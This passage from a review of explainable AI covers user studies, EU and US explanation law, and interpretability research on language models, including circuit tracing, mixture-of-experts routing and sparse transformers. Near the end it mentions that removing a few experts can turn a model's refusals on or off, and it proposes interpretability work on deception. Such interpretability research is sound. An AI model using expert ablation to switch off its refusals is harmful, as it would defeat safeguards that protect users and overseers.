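Local explanations worked well while people could see them but transferred poorly to large houses. Bo and colleagues report that people who had learned either two-case version beat the local group on large houses by $104,600. The averages printed beside that figure differ by $188,200, so we trust the direction of the result more than its size. Generalising from a local formula is risky. On one of the study's screens, the LIME formula for a house subtracts $7,100 from the price for each step up in building grade, and someone who applied this to other houses would conclude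 that better construction makes them cheaper.

Like the single formula, the subglobal and incremental versions cover every house, so they are global in the ordinary sense, and these results don't show that global explanations fail. The single formula did badly because it was a poor description of the forest, and dividing the houses into two cases fixed much of that.

People recalled the single formula's constant term worse than that of the incremental version, although the researchers had expected the single formula to be the easiest to remember. People may have stopped trying to learn a formula that kept failing to match the forest's actual prices. Recall of most other coefficients didn't differ significantly between the groups. People rated all four types as about equally helpful, even though their performance differed greatly between types.

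Two-thirds of the people who tried to join failed the screening questions about how to use the formulas. The results therefore describe people who can already do this kind of arithmetic, which many loan applicants can't do.

A developer could also drop the forest and use the two formulas alone to estimate prices. When Bo and colleagues trained the subglobal version on real sales, its average error was $138,100, only 4% more than the forest's $132,500. In predicting heart disease, the same approach was 71% accurate, compared with 85% for the forest.

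### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies disagree on whether people need global explanations in addition to local ones. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found studies in which global explanations improved understanding and kept users from trusting a model too much, and others in which they only added work. The survey suggests that the type of task explains the difference. If a model classifies a text because of a keyword, a user can check by reading the text. But when a model predicts that someone will commit another crime, the user can't confirm the reason from the case itself, so it helps to know how each variable affects predictions in general. Credit scoring and fraud screening seem to us closer to the second type.

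Three newer studies found little difference between the two kinds of explanation:

- In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), participants saw local and global images together, and about equally many choices relied on each.
- In *CausalXRL* (2026), experts judged explanations of how software agents behave. They gave local models an average of 4.63 for helping them understand and 4.38 for being sufficient. A global graph got 4.50 and 3.75. The graph didn't show how strongly, or in which direction, one factor influenced another, and one expert missed this. The averages would fit a panel of only eight people.
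- *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added text by a language model to explanatory charts. People's ratings of their own understanding rose by 0.36 for local charts and 0.32 for global ones.

All three studies rely heavily on what people said about the explanations. In the house-price experiment, performance differed even though ratings were similar, so we wouldn't conclude from these three studies that scope makes no difference.

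Measuring what people do with a model is difficult because relying on it is good only when it is right. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations in the form of rules or examples often persuaded people to follow a model even when it was wrong. Showing staff the rules of a model that divides its inputs into cases could have the same effect, because a rule such as "many transfers from an account with a low balance" sounds convincing whether or not the transaction is suspicious.

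*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested two kinds of counterfactual explanation. A point counterfactual gives one changed value that would lead to a different output, and an interval counterfactual gives a range of such values. Only people shown intervals relied on the model significantly more than people shown no explanation, and this effect vanished when the researchers hid key features. An interval covers many other inputs, so it is slightly closer to a regional explanation than a point is.

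### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision with serious effects on them. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) points out that this phrase appears both in the articles on what a company must tell people when it collects their data and in the article on what they can ask for later. Information given at collection can only concern the system. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether people could later demand the reasons for a decision about them. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no such right.

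The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, decided otherwise on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. According to the commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good. Under the ruling, as summarised in the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company in this position must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible.

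For a case-dividing model, this suggests that a customer should get the conditions that placed her in her case and the contributions that produced her score, not every formula. SHAP may not satisfy the words "actually applied", because it can credit features that the applied formula doesn't use, as it did with server load in the building. The press release doesn't discuss SHAP or any other method, so this is our reading.

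If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court can therefore examine the whole model, even though the customer is entitled only to an explanation of the decision about her.

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for the system and for the decision. *Article 13*, as reproduced by the European Commission in the version in force since July 2026, requires providers of high-risk AI to make it transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use it) to interpret its output. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, limitations and the known circumstances that affect them. The article doesn't require a readable model, and it requires technical means of explaining outputs only "where applicable".

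The European Commission's *Article 86* covers single decisions. If a deployer relies on certain high-risk AI for a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, this right also applies when an employee makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that these explanations must let people challenge the decision effectively.

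Credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act, as the leasing federation Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). But an amending regulation in July 2026 postponed most of the high-risk rules. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the rules for areas such as credit moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products moved to 2 August 2028.

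It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* delays only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Read literally, the text means Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those are delayed. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, except for those that public authorities use. A lender could therefore keep an old scoring model outside the Act for years by not changing its design significantly.

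In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the specific reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and the lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

| Duty | Who gets the explanation | What it concerns | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, when a company collects data | The person | The system | In force |
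| GDPR, on request | The person | The decision, since the 2025 ruling | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer | The system | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person | The decision | Apparently in force, but unclear in practice |
| US credit law | The refused applicant | The decision | In force |

A separate EU proposal would change the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that it would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Under the proposal, companies could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The law firm DLA Piper reported in mid-2026 that the proposal was still going through the legislative process.

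### When the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests

Most of these legal duties apply between parties who may end up in a dispute, and Bordt and colleagues argue that local post-hoc explanations are unsuitable in such adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, both sides want explanations that expose the model's faults, as do a company that builds a skin cancer detector and the doctors who use it. But a bank that has refused a loan doesn't want to help the applicant prove discrimination.

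Their argument is that an applicant can use an explanation to contest a decision, or to do better next time, only if the explanation is true. But a complicated model has no single true reason for its output, only different summaries of how it behaves around an input. The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the comparison data and the model itself, and each choice can change the explanation. The bank can therefore pick the explanation that suits it best without faking anything, which is harder to detect than a deliberately manipulated model.

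Bordt and colleagues show how much room these choices leave:

- On German credit data with 20 features, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.
- When they replaced boosted trees with logistic regression, fewer than half of a typical applicant's counterfactuals still worked, even though both models had made the same decision.
- On diabetes data, linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but could get quite different SHAP values for a patient on whom they agreed.
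- On breast cancer data, the SHAP values of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same type of model trained on random labels.

They argue that an outside examiner doesn't solve the problem. To check whether the bank's explanations match its model, the examiner must be able to run the model. But an examiner who can run the model doesn't need the explanations, and can test directly whether, for example, it treats men and women differently. Even full access to the code and data wouldn't show which explanation is correct, because there is no single correct explanation.

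We find this convincing for auditors, but less so for applicants, who usually can't run anything. A letter that cites high debt is useful to an applicant who has no debt, because it exposes an error in the records. It is useful even if another method would have put income first. The applicant can also take the letter to an authority or court with the power to look further, as the 2025 ruling provides.

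A regulator could also reduce the bank's freedom by prescribing one method, its settings and the comparison data. This would stop the bank from choosing a different method for each letter, even if no method is more correct than the rest, as Bordt and colleagues would object. The bank would still choose the model, though, and their second and third results show how much that choice matters.

Bordt and colleagues suggest using readable models instead if the law requires real explanations, although they warn that this may impede innovation. They expect that much of their criticism would not apply to these models, but they knew of no research that had tested them in situations where the parties are opposed.

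The bank would still have some freedom. If several readable models are about equally accurate, it can choose the one whose rules look most innocent, perhaps because they use a harmless-looking feature in place of a protected one. It can also choose which true reason to mention, as it did with the applicant who paid off a debt for nothing. But it can't make up a new account of the model for each applicant. If the bank has to deposit its rules with a supervisor before it makes any decisions, the supervisor can check every refusal letter against them.

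## Can large neural networks be made of simple rules and a readable switch?

No large language model is built from simple rules and a readable switch yet. Language models start from a text called a prompt and predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers can now trace much of how a model produced one token from one prompt, which is a local explanation. A global explanation would hold for every prompt, and so far researchers have come close to one only for narrow tasks.

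Many language models contain switches and experts, and several research groups have tried to make these parts readable. We compare their designs with the office forecaster, which has so few rules that people can read them all, along with the switch, before anyone uses the model.

### One prompt or every prompt

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from their company, Anthropic, produced single outputs. Because a neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, they trained a replacement for part of the network, with up to 30 million units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as being inside an acronym. Researchers call these units features, although they are parts of the network, not inputs.

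An attribution graph shows which units were active on a prompt and how strongly each one affected the others. The effect of unit $s$ on unit $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. When the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". In the graph, units for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate units that promote the word's first letter, and these activate units that promote "DAG".

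The graph holds only for its own prompt, for two reasons. First, the replacement is inexact. On a test that left out easy tokens, the replacement for a smaller model matched the original's next token only half the time. Each graph therefore includes corrections that make the replacement match the original on that prompt.

The second reason is that the method holds attention fixed. Attention determines which earlier tokens the network takes information from, so it works somewhat like a switch. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model writes "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" supplied the answer, but not how the model found it. This is like giving the building's working-day formula without saying that it applies only on working days. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs are only locally valid and that the field's goal is a globally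 valid account.

Some of the connections between units are the same for every prompt, so one could try to read those instead. This is difficult because millions of units share a limited number of internal channels, and the resulting interference can create strong connections even between units that are never active together. For a unit that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections had no clear link to games.

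Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they kept only the units active on sums of two numbers below 100. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, units for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" activate a unit that promotes numbers ending in 5. This explanation is regional because it covers all 10,000 sums but nothing else the model does.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured interference in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. They wrote out every direct connection between its tokens, positions, units and outputs, which gave 331 million weights. Some of the largest weights make the model's predictions worse. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, but other connections outweigh it.

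Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output barely increased the model's error, but about 99 million remained. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, account for 90% of the total benefit. Even for this tiny model, one person working full-time at the pace of the clinicians who reviewed the ventilator model would need about 30 years to read those 8 million weights.

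Single weights can also mislead. One unit responds to line breaks in computer code, and its largest positive weights come from a token's position in the text. But a second path, through attention, cancels nearly all of this effect, so position hardly affects the unit. Reading only the first set of weights would be the same mistake as reading the Monday expert's coefficients one at a time.

Turner and colleagues suspect that better filtering won't help much and that researchers need a better set of units. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes one approach, which trains each unit to depend on only a few earlier ones. Whether two units are connected then doesn't depend on the prompt.

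### What do the experts in a language model do?

A mixture-of-experts language model has a set of expert networks in each of many layers, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The router computes a weighted sum for each expert from the numbers that represent the token inside the model, $x$, and converts these sums into weights $g_i(x)$. Only the $k$ experts with the highest weights run, and the layer's output is

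$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Developers use this design to save computation. According to *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), such models can use as little as 2–15% of their parameters on each input.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts in each of its 24 layers and uses four per layer for each token. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so a token could take about $10^{109}$ routes through the model. The experts are neural networks rather than short formulas, and the router that chooses them uses internal numbers that people can't read directly. The model could still be partly readable if each expert had a recognisable function.

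*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts specialise by subject, using three models and exam questions from nine fields. Wang and colleagues listed the experts that each model relied on most in each field. For each pair of fields, they divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one list. The average was 0.87, so in a model that uses eight experts per token, two fields typically shared seven or all eight of their main experts. By default, Wang and colleagues measured routing at the last token of each question. In a multiple-choice exam, that token may belong to the standard format, which could explain some of the overlap.

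In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks instead. They gave a language model the 20 passages in which an expert had the largest effect on the network's internal state, and asked it to label the expert in one sentence. A second language model then used the label to tell ten passages where the expert was active from ten where it wasn't. Most labels had an F1-score above 0.8. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another responds to the names of Iranian provinces and districts.

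They also wrote new sentences to match the labels of 30 experts in OLMoE, a smaller open model. In most cases the matching expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word, which is good evidence that the labels describe something real. In their control test, where each sentence was written for a different expert, the router didn't choose the expert being tested in 80% of cases. This is less convincing because OLMoE uses only eight of its 64 experts per token, so the average expert is unused 87.5% of the time anyway.

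Lasy and colleagues found that experts have many unrelated jobs. For each expert, they took the 20 learned units that best predicted when the router would choose it and sorted them by meaning into about 50 groups. If an expert had one subject, all 20 units should fall into one group, whereas random units would cover about 17. The average was 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One group is a strict standard, since a subject such as medicine could reasonably span several, but no ordinary subject would explain the expert that handled herbs and spices as well as a type of instruction in C and C++.

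They also tested how well different labels predict when the router uses an expert. The table gives average F1-scores, where 1 is perfect and the expert was active in 15% of the passages:

| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict that the expert is active | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The expert's most common tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels made by Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
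| Lasy and colleagues' descriptions | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Herbst and colleagues' scores were higher partly because their test was easier. Half of their passages were positive, so always answering "active" would have scored 0.67. Their positive examples also came from passages where the expert had a large effect. A label can describe those passages correctly and still miss most of the expert's other uses, which a readable switch would have to cover. Even with Lasy and colleagues' longer descriptions, predictions that an expert in gpt-oss-20b would be active were right only about 47% of the time.

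Other researchers have found that removing a small set of experts can turn a model's refusals of unsafe requests on or off. Lasy and colleagues reply that this shows those experts take part in refusals, but doesn't show that they do nothing else. We agree, though an operator could still use such a finding to control one behaviour without being able to infer what else removing the experts would change.

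### Why efficient cases needn't be recognisable

Training rewards the model for predicting text well and for spreading tokens across all its experts. Neither goal requires the tokens sent to one expert to have anything in common. Text also contains far more topics and grammatical patterns than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle many of them.

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why an expert's topics might be unrelated. One is that topics interfere less within an expert if they rarely occur together. A text about spices seldom contains C++ instructions, so one expert can learn to handle both without confusing them.

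The other is the pressure to spread work evenly among the experts. If a training batch contains only legal documents, the router can use all its experts only by dividing the legal text among them. This argument seems weaker for OLMoE, because its batches contain 4 million tokens and should cover many subjects. Lasy and colleagues didn't train models with different batch sizes to test it.

### More experts with narrower jobs

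If each expert handles too many kinds of input, developers can add experts. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) tested this on image recognition. With 32 experts, one expert handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. As the number rose to 1,024, experts increasingly specialised in a single class of image. In language models, Herbst and colleagues found that individual neurons were easier to match to single concepts when the router used a smaller share of the experts. However, their method favours mixtures over ordinary networks, because they searched every expert for the best neuron and so had many more chances of finding a good match in a mixture.

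Two language models from 2025 apply this idea. Lasy and colleagues cite MONET ("mixture of monosemantic experts") as evidence that routing becomes easier to interpret with many more experts. MoE-X, from *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), has many neurons but activates only a few for any token. Lasy and colleagues object that designs with very many experts need more than is efficient for the available computation, or than strong open models normally have.

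More experts also make the model harder to survey. At the clinicians' pace, surveying 1,024 experts would take about a working day per layer, which is feasible for a company. But this estimate holds only if a short label is enough to describe an expert that is itself a neural network.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) simplifies both the experts and the switch. Each expert is a rank-1 map, which measures how far the token's internal representation points in one direction and adds a multiple of a second direction to the output. The router compares the token's representation with a stored direction for each expert and favours the experts whose directions are at the smallest angle to it. The paper reports that people can work out what an expert does from its stored direction, without running the model on text to see when the expert is active. Of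 these designs, this one is closest to a readable switch. But 86% of the experts used for the same token differed between contexts, so a reader can't predict the route from the token alone.

### Replacing a layer with linear maps

In July 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, proposed imitating part of a trained network with many linear maps, only a few of which are active for any input. In general form, the output is

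$$\hat{y} = \sum_t g_t(x)\, M_t x$$

where $M_t$ is a linear map and most of the switches $g_t(x)$ are zero. If exactly one switch were on for each input, this would be a case-dividing model with a linear expert in each case.

Several maps can be active at once, so a reader has to add them up, as with Oiwa and Fujimaki's partition-wise models. The maps are also large. Even in a network as narrow as Turner and colleagues' tiny model, which represents each token with 256 numbers, an unrestricted map has 65,536 coefficients. The coefficients and switches both apply to the network's internal numbers, so people would first have to work out what those numbers mean. The mixture approximates the original layer, so researchers need to test how closely it matches. Lindsey and colleagues presented it as a preliminary update with incomplete results.

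### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, gradually tightening the limit until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. This left each neuron with only a few connections for a person to follow.

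Researchers removed as many parts of a model as possible while keeping its performance on a task, to find out how it performs that task. The parts that remain form a circuit. Across 20 simple tasks, circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted text equally well. One circuit closes a quotation with the correct mark, using 12 parts and nine connections. In this circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks, another records whether the mark is single or double, and attention copies the type to the end of the quotation.

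Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far and checks whether the average is high. Two open brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, but two in 40 tokens average only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in ten. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. A readable model should let researchers predict errors on new inputs from its rules, as this one did.

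The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of equal ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models, and found it hard to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

The first author, posting as leogao (2025), calls the circuits "global rather than datapoint dependent". They hold for many prompts, but each covers a single task, so we would call them regional. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, only nine of which belong to the circuit. The bracket circuit's components have about 1,500 connections. Gao and colleagues think someone could trace the quotation circuit without knowing the task beforehand, but probably not the bracket circuit.

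*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but showed that removing parts can create a mechanism that the full model doesn't use. In one test, a circuit of about 30 parts was still over 95% accurate on a nonsensical task, continuing with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", needed about ten parts.

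In another test, a sentence names two people, and the model has to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. Drori extracted circuits using only sentences that name a man and a woman, so "match the first name" and "choose the opposite of the second" always gave the same answer. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. Drori attributes this failure to the method for extracting circuits rather than to sparse training.

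Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started with individual weights rather than a chosen task. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program to detect those places. For example, one weight mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted". A program passed if it applied to no more than half of the text, restoring the weight only where the program applied recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

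On new text, 15% of the non-zero weights in one sparse model and 9.6% in another had short descriptions that reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training helps, but at least 85% of the non-zero weights in each sparse model still have no reliable short description. Even a passing description gives only when a weight matters, not what it does then.

### Comparison with a small case-dividing model

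| Design | Is the switch readable? | Are the rules readable? | Are there few enough to survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office forecaster | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary mixture-of-experts model | Descriptions predict it only moderately well | No, each expert is a neural network | There are few experts but far too many routes |
| Many narrow experts | More so as the number of experts grows | Only if each expert is also simple | Less so as the number grows |
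| Sparse mixture of linear maps | Only if people can interpret the internal numbers | Linear, with the same condition | Not yet shown |
| Weight-sparse transformer | For some simple tasks | For some simple tasks | For one task, but not for the whole model |

The last test may matter less if language models do the reading, as they did for Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim. A computer can check millions of descriptions, more than any person has time to read. The harder problem is that most parts of these networks don't yet have a short, accurate description.

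Gao and colleagues suggest a more modest goal for large models: studying one important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. They would train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate between the two models' internal states. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's record of whether a quotation had opened with a single or double mark. When they translated this change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with the other mark. For a behaviour such as deception, developers would also have to show that the sparse model captures the dense model's real mechanism, including on prompts they haven't tried.
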